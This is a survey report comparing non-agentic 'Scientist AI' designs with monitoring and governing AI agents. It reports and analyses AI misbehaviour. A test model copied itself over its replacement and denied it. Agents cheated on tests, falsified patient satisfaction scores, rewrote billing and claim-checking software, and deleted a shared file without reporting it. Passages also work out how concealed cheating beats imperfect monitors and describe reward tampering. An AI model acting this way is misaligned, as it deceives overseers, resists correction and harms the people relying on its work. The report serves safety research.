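# Non-agentic AI compared with monitoring and governing AI agents

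## What makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools, with limited supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Chatbots run on the same models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on its output.

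Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Montreal to Lisbon. She asks a model which direct flight is cheapest, and it reads a list of fares, answers in a sentence and stops. She can check the answer before she buys a ticket. If she wants the same model to book the flight, it has to use an airline's website to pick the fare, enter her passport number, decline the insurance and pay. A mistake during booking can cost her money before she knows about it.

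The second use needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to tools. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of available tools. The model only ever produces text, in this case the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a fare search for 3 March. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or spending.

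A commercial product can fall on both sides of this line. AI Mode, the conversational part of Google's search engine, finds flights, tracks their prices and builds an itinerary, but travellers buy the ticket from the airline or a booking site, according to Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*. They can, however, book a hotel room inside AI Mode. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* attributes this difference to airline distribution economics, fraud controls and complicated fares, not to a weakness in the model.

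In this report, a developer trains a model or builds an agent, and a deployer runs an agent for users. If an airline offers its customers a booking assistant, the airline is the deployer, and the developers are the software firm that built the assistant and the company that trained the model inside it. One company can train the model, build the agent and run it.

### Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness

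Economists and computer scientists traditionally define a rational agent as something that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences, and chooses the action it expects to best satisfy those preferences. No real system does this exactly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) keep the idea of choice and divide agency into three parts, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

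Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. Affordances are the actions a system can take, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Goal-directedness, the hardest of the three to define, is the tendency to choose outputs for the outcomes they bring about. Bengio and colleagues describe it as breaking a symmetry, meaning that the system favours one state of the world over another when everything else is equal. A chess program, for example, is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing.

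Their other example is a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, and a little arithmetic shows what they mean. Take a classifier for medical scans, and suppose that 30 in every 100 scans of a certain kind show a tumour. The usual training method charges the classifier a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The average penalty is lowest when the classifier reports 30%, so the data alone fix the answer. Now let the designer count every tumour case twice. The best report becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. Nothing about the patients has changed; somebody has put a preference into the system. (It may be an excellent preference. Missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.)

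A system that lacks any one of the three parts is less than a full agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but unable to move, may be brilliant and want many things but has no affordances. Computers rarely lack affordances entirely, since even a system sealed off from the internet affects the people who read its answers. A system without goal-directedness is something like the unweighted classifier, which can be very knowledgeable but has no goal that depends on how people use its reports. A self-driving car, whose intelligence is limited to one narrow field, acts and has a goal but cannot plan much beyond the road.

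Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three parts to pose the dangers they worry about, and that removing one would deal with most of the ways people could lose control of it. The claim doesn't cover a person who uses a harmless-looking system for a harmful end.

Whether something is an agent also depends on the whole system, not just the model. On this account, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals. But a scaffold can write a goal into the model's input. The model will then produce what a person with that goal would plausibly have written, and the scaffold can carry it out. So a model may lack two of the three parts while the system that includes it has all three. Changing the scaffold can therefore change whether the system is an agent, even if no one retrains the model.

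### The criteria of the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues had a more practical problem, which was to decide which products to put on a list. They decline to offer a new definition of agency and draw four criteria from earlier work, all of which a product must meet:

- **Autonomy:** it operates with minimal human oversight and makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
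- **Goal complexity:** it pursues a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals. The test is whether it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction:** it changes things through its tools and does more than converse. It must have write access to a computer and be able to choose among tools.
- **Generality:** it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

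Whether the system in the flight example qualifies depends on details like these. A system that only looks up fares and reports them has no write access, so it is excluded. One that can fill in the airline's form, and could just as easily reorganise the traveller's calendar, would meet the criteria.

The Index's criterion of environmental interaction corresponds to what Bengio and colleagues call affordances, but sets a minimum threshold, and its generality criterion covers one aspect of intelligence. The two frameworks match less well on goals. The Index considers how long a chain of steps a product can carry out towards an objective set by the user, whereas Bengio and colleagues ask whether the system itself favours some outcomes over others. A chatbot with virtually no tools would fail the Index's test, but would still be goal-directed in their sense if its answers were subtly slanted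 towards some outcome. The Index's criteria are good for finding agents that exist as products, but they can't show that every system left off the list is free of goals.

### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy, the first of the Index's criteria, matches none of the three parts of agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and grades it from 1 to 5 by the role left to the user. Booking a trip to Lisbon might go as follows at each level.

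| Level | User's role | The trip to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller searches and decides. The agent explains a fare's refund rules when she asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. It compares flights while she looks at hotels, and she can take over its share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks her whether a 6 a.m. departure is worth the saving. She can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take the controls. |
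| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses everything and stops only when it needs a password or her consent to pay. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books the whole trip. She can read the activity log, a stored record of what it did, and press an off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues work through a research task in the same way, keeping the model, the tools and the request constant at all five levels. They argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has high autonomy and very little agency. They grant that capability influences the choice of level, which is to be expected, since every pause for approval takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

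Such scales are older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to grade risk inside companies. It traces them back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely, and compares them with the driving automation levels that regulators use for cars.

Levels from different scales do not match, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale on which the person consults the machine at level 2 ("AI as a consultant"), whereas at level 3 in the table above, the machine consults the person. The compendium also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the AI Agent Index places some web-browsing agents at levels 4 to 5. These statements need not conflict, because one scale in the compendium defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight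 or control, while level 5 in the table means only that the user can't steer the current task. The rest of this report uses the level numbers in the table.

### How developers train the models, and what misalignment is

Goal-directedness can come from a scaffold's code, which anyone with access can read, or from training, which makes it harder to identify. In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio describes this training in two stages.

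The first stage is pretraining. The developer has the model imitate an enormous quantity of human writing, along with images and video, and the model picks up encyclopaedic knowledge as it does so. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the developer's software adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely and low-scoring behaviour less so. Developers use it in three ways:

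- They reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and the model learns to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.
- They reward completed tasks in which the model uses software tools or deals with people. This is agentic training.
- They reward responses that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts the raters would approve of. This is alignment training.

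The scores stop when training ends, but the adjusted network still behaves as though it were being scored. Researchers describe this behavior by saying that a model "seeks" or "tries" to get something. Bengio calls such words shorthand for a mechanism, and the argument does not require the model to have experiences or human-like intentions.

Misalignment occurs when the resulting behaviour is not what people wanted. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes other than those that developers and users intend. Flattery is a familiar example. Raters often prefer agreeable answers to true ones, and the model learns to be agreeable. The booking agent could go wrong in a similar way if the scoring program checks only whether a practice run reaches a confirmation page.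 A run in which the agent ticks a false declaration to get there would then score as high as an honest run.

Nobody in that story asked for dishonesty. Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour like this, which arises from training without any designer specifying it. They regard it as the root of the worry about misaligned systems.

It is less clear how much of a model's goal-directedness comes from each stage of training. The 2025 paper on the three parts of agency classifies a model trained purely on text as not goal-directed. The 2026 paper says that imitating human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, and that reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse. These views are compatible, because a training method that favours no outcome may still produce a model that reproduces the aims of the people it imitates. So leaving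 out reinforcement learning may not be enough to produce a system without goals.

### What agents do in late 2026

Agents already do a good deal of office work on computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. As examples of more advanced work, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

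Ordinary jobs are proving harder to hand over completely. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. Newer models followed within weeks, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. Agents are still improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the best agent matched or beat the paid professional's work on 15.8% of a collection of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% when the test came out.

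### Three proposals for reducing the risk

The first proposal is to build non-agentic AI, meaning capable systems that answer questions or make predictions but have no goals of their own and little or no power to act. The best-developed version is the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues are pursuing at the nonprofit LawZero. In this design, a trained model estimates how probable statements are, and any agency a task requires goes into scaffold code that people can inspect.

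The second approach is to accept agents and make their behaviour visible to the people responsible for them. It relies mainly on identifiers that show others they are dealing with an agent, monitoring while the agent runs, and activity logs for review afterwards.

The third is to govern agents through rules and duties for the agents themselves and for their developers, deployers and users. These rules can come from company policies or legislation, and they set out, for example, which actions need a person's approval and who is responsible for damage an agent causes.

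## The case for building AI that does not act on its own

Much of what people want from a very capable AI system is knowledge, such as whether a drug will work or a bridge will hold. A system can supply that knowledge without acting on it. So if the danger comes mainly from systems that pursue goals, developers could perhaps build knowledgeable systems that don't pursue any. Researchers were making this argument long before AI agents went on sale, but they have disagreed about what developers must leave out of such a system.

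### Oracles, tools and services

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Nobody knew how to give a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) the right motives, and restricting it to answers looked easier. The paper reviews possible restrictions, including physical isolation and rules for the people asking questions, and finds weaknesses throughout. An oracle with aims of its own could still act through its answers, by choosing those most likely to persuade its keepers to let it out. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous.

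Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to leave out the aims as well. His model in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, an essay from the same year, was Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it without aiming to make the driver follow it. A "tool AI" would do the same for harder questions. It would calculate which action would maximise a quantity the user cares about, then show her that action, its alternatives and its likely side effects. Unlike an agent, it would not carry the action out. The safeguard is the user, who may overlook a danger in the plan. Someone who asks for the best plan to double a company's profits and gets 400 pages back may not notice a terrible step on page 212.

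The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needed a single all-purpose system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each of which does one bounded job with a fixed amount of time and computing power. One translates, another designs circuits, and others help to develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, although none of them would have long-range goals. People do mostly give AI systems one bounded job at a time, as Drexler proposed, but the same general model does nearly all of the jobs.

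In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) distinguished his proposal from older thinking about oracles, in which the oracle might have an agent inside it. Armstrong and his co-authors asked how to contain such an agent, whereas Bengio wants to avoid building one.

### Why training might produce dangerous goals

An AI system could kill someone by mistake, but Bengio thinks it would wipe out humanity only if it had both the capability and something like an intention to do so, because that would take many coordinated actions over a long period. He doubts that anyone will stop capabilities from growing, given how companies and countries compete, so he aims to remove the intention instead.

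Bengio and colleagues (2025) give reasons for expecting harmful intentions in AI. Their first premise is that training by reward produces goals nobody specified. This can happen when the reward measures the wrong thing. They tell an apocryphal story about a nail factory that was given a quota for the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to a quota by weight, the factory made enormous, useless ones. Adding more rules helps less than one might hope, because ruling out every unacceptable way to meet a target could mean writing out exponentially many cases, which is also why tax law has loopholes.

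An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In a 2022 experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a video game only for collecting a coin, which lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. During training, pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level had produced the same behaviour, so both had earned the same rewards.

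Bengio and colleagues add a more extreme possibility, which they call reward tampering, and explain it with a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish. A grown grizzly can simply take the fish. In an AI system the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A system that understands its own training could work out that all its past successes had one thing in common, which is that this number went up.
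2. If it could write the number itself, it would get the maximum reward at every step without doing any task.
3. Its operators would put a stop to this if they noticed. A system that maximises long-term reward would therefore have a reason to hide its plans until nobody could stop it.

Proponents of non-agentic AI cite a 2022 analysis by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, which found that under fairly mild assumptions, the best policy for long-term reward involves tampering with the reward. That result applies to an ideal reward maximiser. A trained network may be much messier, and the result doesn't show how close a real network comes to the ideal.

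The second premise is that self-preservation and control are useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed this idea, and people usually call such intermediate aims instrumental goals. Suppose an agent has a week to find a cheap flight to Lisbon. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it runs all week, but a 20% chance of being switched off before it finds anything. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the off-switch would raise that to 90%. The calculation would be the same for an agent trying to cure malaria with the same probabilities.

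Developers could give the agent a second goal of leaving its off-switch alone. Bengio and colleagues accept that a perfectly specified safety goal would keep these risks low. But they expect an imperfect one to conflict with the main goal, which would give the agent a reason to look for loopholes. The second premise therefore depends on the first, because self-preservation would be a much smaller worry if developers could specify goals well.

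Some experimental evidence points to self-preservation in AI models. In one test that Bengio describes in his talk, a model found a note in its files saying that a new version would replace it. It copied itself into the new version's place and, when asked what had happened, claimed not to know. The researchers had designed the scenario to see whether this could happen, so the result shows that a model can behave this way but gives little idea of how often one would.

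The third premise concerns capability. Training a system to score well on a measure of what developers want at first brings it closer to what they want, much as test preparation at first improves a pupil's knowledge. Past some point, however, the score keeps rising while the system gets worse at what they want, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A more capable system can raise the score further, so it is more likely to reach that point. It can also do more damage when it gets there, and is better at hiding what it is doing. Bengio and colleagues also don't expect people to be able to strike a lasting bargain with such a system, because bargains tend to hold only while neither side is sure of winning a fight.

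They appeal to the precautionary principle because the harm could be as bad as human extinction and nobody knows how likely it is. They say the same situation has led scientists to hold back on geoengineering and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. The cautious course, they argue, is to build intelligent AI without giving it goals or the means to act. Their Scientist AI would predict what agents do without being one, much as Bengio says in *Introducing LawZero* that a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one.

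The precautionary step needs more support than the other steps get. Going without agents also has downsides, some of them possibly large, such as a delayed cure, and the precautionary principle alone provides no way to compare a certain loss with a catastrophe of unknown probability. The step is much more persuasive if a non-agentic system can deliver most of the benefits, because caution then means giving up little.

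### Bengio's account of the misbehaviour of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments, cheated on their tasks and launched cyberattacks. In his September post, Bengio treats these incidents as roughly what the argument predicts. He says that a trained model searches, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and that a larger model with more training searches better. He suggests predicting how a more capable agent will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in its place. Such a goal-seeker would flatter the people who rate it and resist replacement. It would also communicate and work with other agents if their goals overlapped with its own. Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses, and expects such behaviour to worsen unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models.

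This account doesn't explain why models that have read an enormous amount about right and wrong, and can explain a safety rule when asked, would break it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Bengio, Metger and Baum, 2026) offers an explanation based on incentives. In its setup, an agent is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward on average, even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle, whereas a person of goodwill would treat it as evidence of what its writers wanted. Training the model separately to be good may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

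### Two arguments on other grounds

Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues reach a similar-sounding conclusion with no premise about hidden goals. They wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They grade systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between branches of the program, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides whether to take another step. At the top it writes and runs new code. (This scale is separate from the five levels of autonomy, which go by the user's role.)

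"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers how each level of autonomy affects values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and finds that the risk to people grows as users give up control. An assistant that can open only one email can leak only that email, but if it can read the whole mailbox and write its own scripts, an ordinary bug could expose everything. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. The computers had no goals but were faulty, which people discovered by checking the warning against other systems.

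This argument is harder to dispute than Bengio's, since everyone agrees that software has bugs, but it is less clear about how much autonomy is too much. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, so the top grade, read literally, covers products in wide use. Mitchell and her co-authors object specifically to agents that do this beyond limits people set in advance, and which agents that includes depends largely on how tight the limits are.

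In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. People combine these three qualities, and he thinks a machine that also did would be suited to replacing them, while a machine that lacked any one would be more of a tool. He also doubts that anyone could keep a machine with all three under control. He would allow systems that are highly intelligent or autonomous within a narrow field, such as those that predict protein structures or drive cars. To enforce this limit, he proposes legal caps on computing power of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Developers who combined all three qualities would also face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even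 if they had not been careless.

These arguments lead to different conclusions about particular systems, though they are easy to mistake for versions of the same proposal. The table lists what each seems to imply for some imaginary cases.

| Imaginary system | Bengio and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant general question-answerer with no tools, whose training left it with hidden goals | Should not be built: it could manipulate its readers | Little objection, since people decide what to do with the answers | Allowed under strict safety rules, if it stays below the computing caps |
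| A mediocre agent that runs a firm's accounts by writing its own code, with no limits or supervision | Could do damage, but is not clever enough to escape human control | Should not be built | Allowed, with lighter rules |
| A brilliant general agent that must ask a person to approve every action | Still dangerous: it could deceive the person | More acceptable, because a person keeps control | Depends on whether the approvals really reduce its autonomy |

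Only the case made by Bengio and colleagues depends on whether training produces the hidden goals in the top row.

### Is the misbehaviour just fixable cheating?

A sceptic can accept that models cheat and still deny that they have dangerous goals. An agent that tampers with a test to make its code pass has learned to get the task marked as done, which is very different from wanting to survive. Participants in the discussion around *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draw roughly this distinction. One of them doubts that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, would take control of its own reward if it could, and thinks it is determined to solve the task only in certain kinds of coding work. The same writer adds that if the trend towards solving tasks at all costs continues, reward training could become unsafe anyway, for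 much the same reasons.

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which gave seven models a coding task in which a test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could satisfy only one of them. The two Claude models followed the specification, while the other five tried to pass the test. Runs in which those five had cheated 88% of the time were then repeated with one added sentence stating which should take priority. Cheating fell to 0 of 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. If the cheating had come from a deep-seated drive to get the reward, clarifying the instructions should not have stopped it.

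The agents' reasoning in the original runs is less reassuring, because some of them understood the rule against what they were doing but found a reason why it didn't apply. They called the tests "the source of truth", or decided that the rule was meant for "the normal case". Bengio, Metger and Baum argue that training on reward can favour this kind of motivated reasoning, even when nobody scores the reasoning.

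Comparisons between developers also favour the sceptic. The security company Gray Swan tests models in 25 scenarios where an agent can cheat, for instance by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Reinforcement learning is standard practice across the industry, so it can't by itself explain a spread this wide, and the way developers do it evidently makes a great difference.

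But a low score has two possible explanations, because an agent may have stopped cheating or may have become better at hiding it. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, an essay on the same forum, points out that a penalty for lying looks the same to the training process as a penalty for getting caught. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) works out when this matters. Take an agent that faces a task it can't solve. Giving up earns 0, and so does a cheat that the monitor detects, while an undetected cheat earns 1. Let d_O be the chance that the monitor catches an open cheat and d_K the chance that it catches a concealed one. Let k be the cost of cheating and c the extra cost of concealing it. The average payoffs are then:

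- open cheating: 1 − d_O − k
- concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K is greater than c. If the monitor catches 80% of open cheats and 20% of concealed ones, with k at 0.05 and c at 0.1, open cheating has an expected reward of 0.15 and concealed cheating 0.65, so training pushes the agent towards concealment. Giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor caught more than 85% of concealed cheats.

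A better remedy in the same analysis is to remove the reward for the cheat altogether, for example by correcting the program that scores the task. Concealed cheating then yields −0.15 whether or not anyone detects it. Developers can also reward agents for reporting problems. Reward training therefore need not teach concealment, which counts against the strongest version of the premise.

Agents can also cheat in serious ways. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents under pressure to hit a target will break rules without being told to. In one case, Qwen3.6-27B had to raise a hospital's patient satisfaction score, and it changed scores of 80 to 84 in the patient records to scores above 90. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused a direct order to bill for more expensive treatments than patients had received. When it was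 given only a financial target, it achieved the same result by rewriting the software that assigns billing codes and the software that checks claims.

Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that several advanced models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. It calls a model that acts on such reasoning a reward-seeker, whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

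On this evidence, reward training often produces behaviour that nobody asked for, and developers can remove much of it when they know what to look for. The evidence for lasting goals such as self-preservation is much weaker and comes mostly from contrived tests, so it does not show that reward training reliably leads to dangerous goals. But the precautionary argument requires only a chance too large to ignore. The repairs give some reason to think that chance is real, because a developer can clarify an instruction or correct a scoring program only after noticing the fault, and a more capable agent will find more of the faults that the developer has missed.

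## How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero wants to build a highly intelligent system with few ways to act and no goals of its own, according to its non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives the detailed design, Bengio and colleagues describe a system that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the system outputs 0.05.

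The design has three stages. Software separates facts in the training text from records of what people said. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns from the sorted text to estimate probabilities. When somebody asks a question, a scaffold either releases or withholds the Predictor's answer.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in the narrow sense that its answers should depend on the data and some starting assumptions, and never on the effects the answers would have. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still give wrong answers.

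### Facts and records of who said what

Because a model that imitates human writing may also pick up the writers' aims, LawZero wants the Predictor to explain text instead of continuing it. The preparatory step, contextualization, turns all the raw text into records of two kinds:

- **Factual observation:** a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 would be one.
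- **Communication act:** a record that a named source said something, with details such as where and when.

Ordinary text becomes a communication act by default. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would correctly record that the society made this claim in 2025, but would leave open whether the claim is true. Similarly, a document containing the instruction to ignore all previous instructions would become a report that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the system harder to hijack, although they leave the study of such attacks to future work.

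Bengio and colleagues argue that the sorting doesn't require a position on philosophical disputes, such as whether moral claims can be true at all, because the record "A said that torture is wrong" is true or false whatever one thinks about morality. However, their argument for the Predictor's accuracy covers only claims that have a definite truth value, and they don't promise that the system would discover moral truths.

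The larger difficulty is that nobody has published a way to do the sorting. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm. Software would have to go through an enormous amount of text and decide, for instance, whether a table in a medical paper is a measurement or a claim by its authors. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and suggest handling them with data-quality checks and by making the system less confident. LawZero also can't save work by starting from an existing language model, because the Predictor may learn only from contextualized data.

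### Estimating what is true

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that results from starting with some initial probabilities (the prior) and updating them on all the data. Suppose the data record that a shop said its herb cures migraine, and that the prior probability of this is 5%. Shops praise their products whether or not they work, so suppose this one would make the claim with probability 90% if the herb worked and 80% if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives:

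(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%

The shop's claim has hardly changed the probability that the herb works. A successful trial has a probability of 80% if the herb works and 10% if it doesn't, so adding measurements from one raises the probability that the herb works to about 32%. A model that learned to continue the shop's web page would only have learned that "cures" is likely to come before "migraine".

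Bengio and colleagues write P₀ for the prior, D_n for a fixed data set of n records, and P_n = P₀(· | D_n) for the posterior. The Predictor, Q, takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of P_n(y | x). The prior assigns probabilities to causal models, which are programs that specify how some things in the world cause others. Shorter programs get a higher probability, and the prior is supposed to be neutral about which outcomes are good.

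"The herb cures migraine" is a latent variable in this example, meaning something the data do not show directly but that could explain them. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the training procedure must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true, even in fields where the data contain few measurements.

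It may still be much worse at this in politics or history, where nearly all the evidence consists of what people said. Bengio and colleagues respond that facts are usually the most economical explanation of what people say. If a hundred people in Lisbon complain about rain on Tuesday, the single fact that it rained explains all their complaints. Bengio and colleagues present this claim as an assumption to test, which seems right, because a widespread myth can also explain why a hundred people say the same thing.

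No computer could calculate the posterior exactly, so the network only approximates it, and the data are limited too. Bengio and colleagues make their accuracy claims for the limit of plentiful data and computing power, and propose wide safety margins until then. They prove that, with enough computing power, the Predictor will almost never assign a high probability to something whose posterior probability is not high. But the proof assumes much of what a user would want to know, namely that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. On safety, they argue that approximation adds errors and uncertainty but no reward for influencing the world.

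### The Explainer

The Predictor can answer a question directly in a single quick calculation, or it can use a second trained model called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes latent statements that might be relevant to the question, the Predictor estimates how probable they are, and the system averages over the possibilities.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry. The Explainer proposes the statement "the main girder has corroded", and the Predictor assigns it a probability of 20%. If the Predictor also gives the bridge a 60% chance of holding with a corroded girder and a 99% chance with a sound one, the answer is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 91%. The engineer can see the statement along with the answer and inspect the girder. In mathematics, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a quick guess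 would.

An explanation is less useful if it doesn't reflect what the network has learned. A network might learn to predict what an inspector would conclude about the bridge rather than whether the bridge will hold. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as an objection to their design. Part of their reply is that the Predictor uses the explanations to calculate its probabilities. If it gave the probabilities above but put the bridge's overall chance of holding at 99%, its numbers would contradict each other, and training penalises contradictions. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could also contain knowledge that no statement expresses.

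### Predicting without steering

A system can make accurate predictions and still be dangerous. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can make his prediction come true by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. A spectator who can't influence the match could only try to work out which team is stronger.

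Any widely used forecasting system will have some influence, since people act on forecasts. LawZero's solution is to train the Predictor in a way that never rewards it for using that influence. This requirement, called consequence-invariance, rules out the reinforcement learning on outcomes that developers use for agents. The training score can depend only on how well the Predictor's probabilities match the posterior for a fixed data set.

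It also restricts how developers choose between saved versions of a model. Suppose LawZero released ten versions of the Predictor and kept the one whose forecasts of bank failures came true most often. That version might have won because its alarming forecasts started bank runs. LawZero would therefore have to choose using only the fixed data. Events after release can be added to the data for a later training run as ordinary records. The Predictor's answers might influence those records, but the current run does not reward it for that influence.

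One objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, and an agent pursuing it might seize computers or make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would never favour a Predictor for doing either, because nothing it did to the world could improve its score on data that already exist. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers. It can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as it can with any other cause and effect.

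The formal definition involves swapping futures that the prior treats as equivalent. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a counter that moves one step at a time along a number line. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the actual chance of that step. A system could forecast 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. These forecasts would be perfectly accurate, and they would also move the counter to 5.

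A consequence-invariant Predictor could not steer the counter to 5. Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so swapping them must leave the Predictor's behaviour unchanged. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right when the counter is at 3, it must also forecast a 75% chance of a step to the left at −3, which would drive the counter away from 5. It could still steer the counter to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in the same place.

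Real outcomes may have few mirror images of this kind, and the protection the definition gives depends on how many there are. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They require only that training treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike, not that every Predictor have this symmetry, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident.

### When several answers would come true

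Some forecasts change the probability of the event they predict. Suppose people ignore a published forecast that puts a bank's chance of failing below 10%, and the bank then has a 2% chance of failing. A published forecast above 50% starts a run, which raises the chance to 95%. The system's forecast would then be correct whether it published 2% or 95%.

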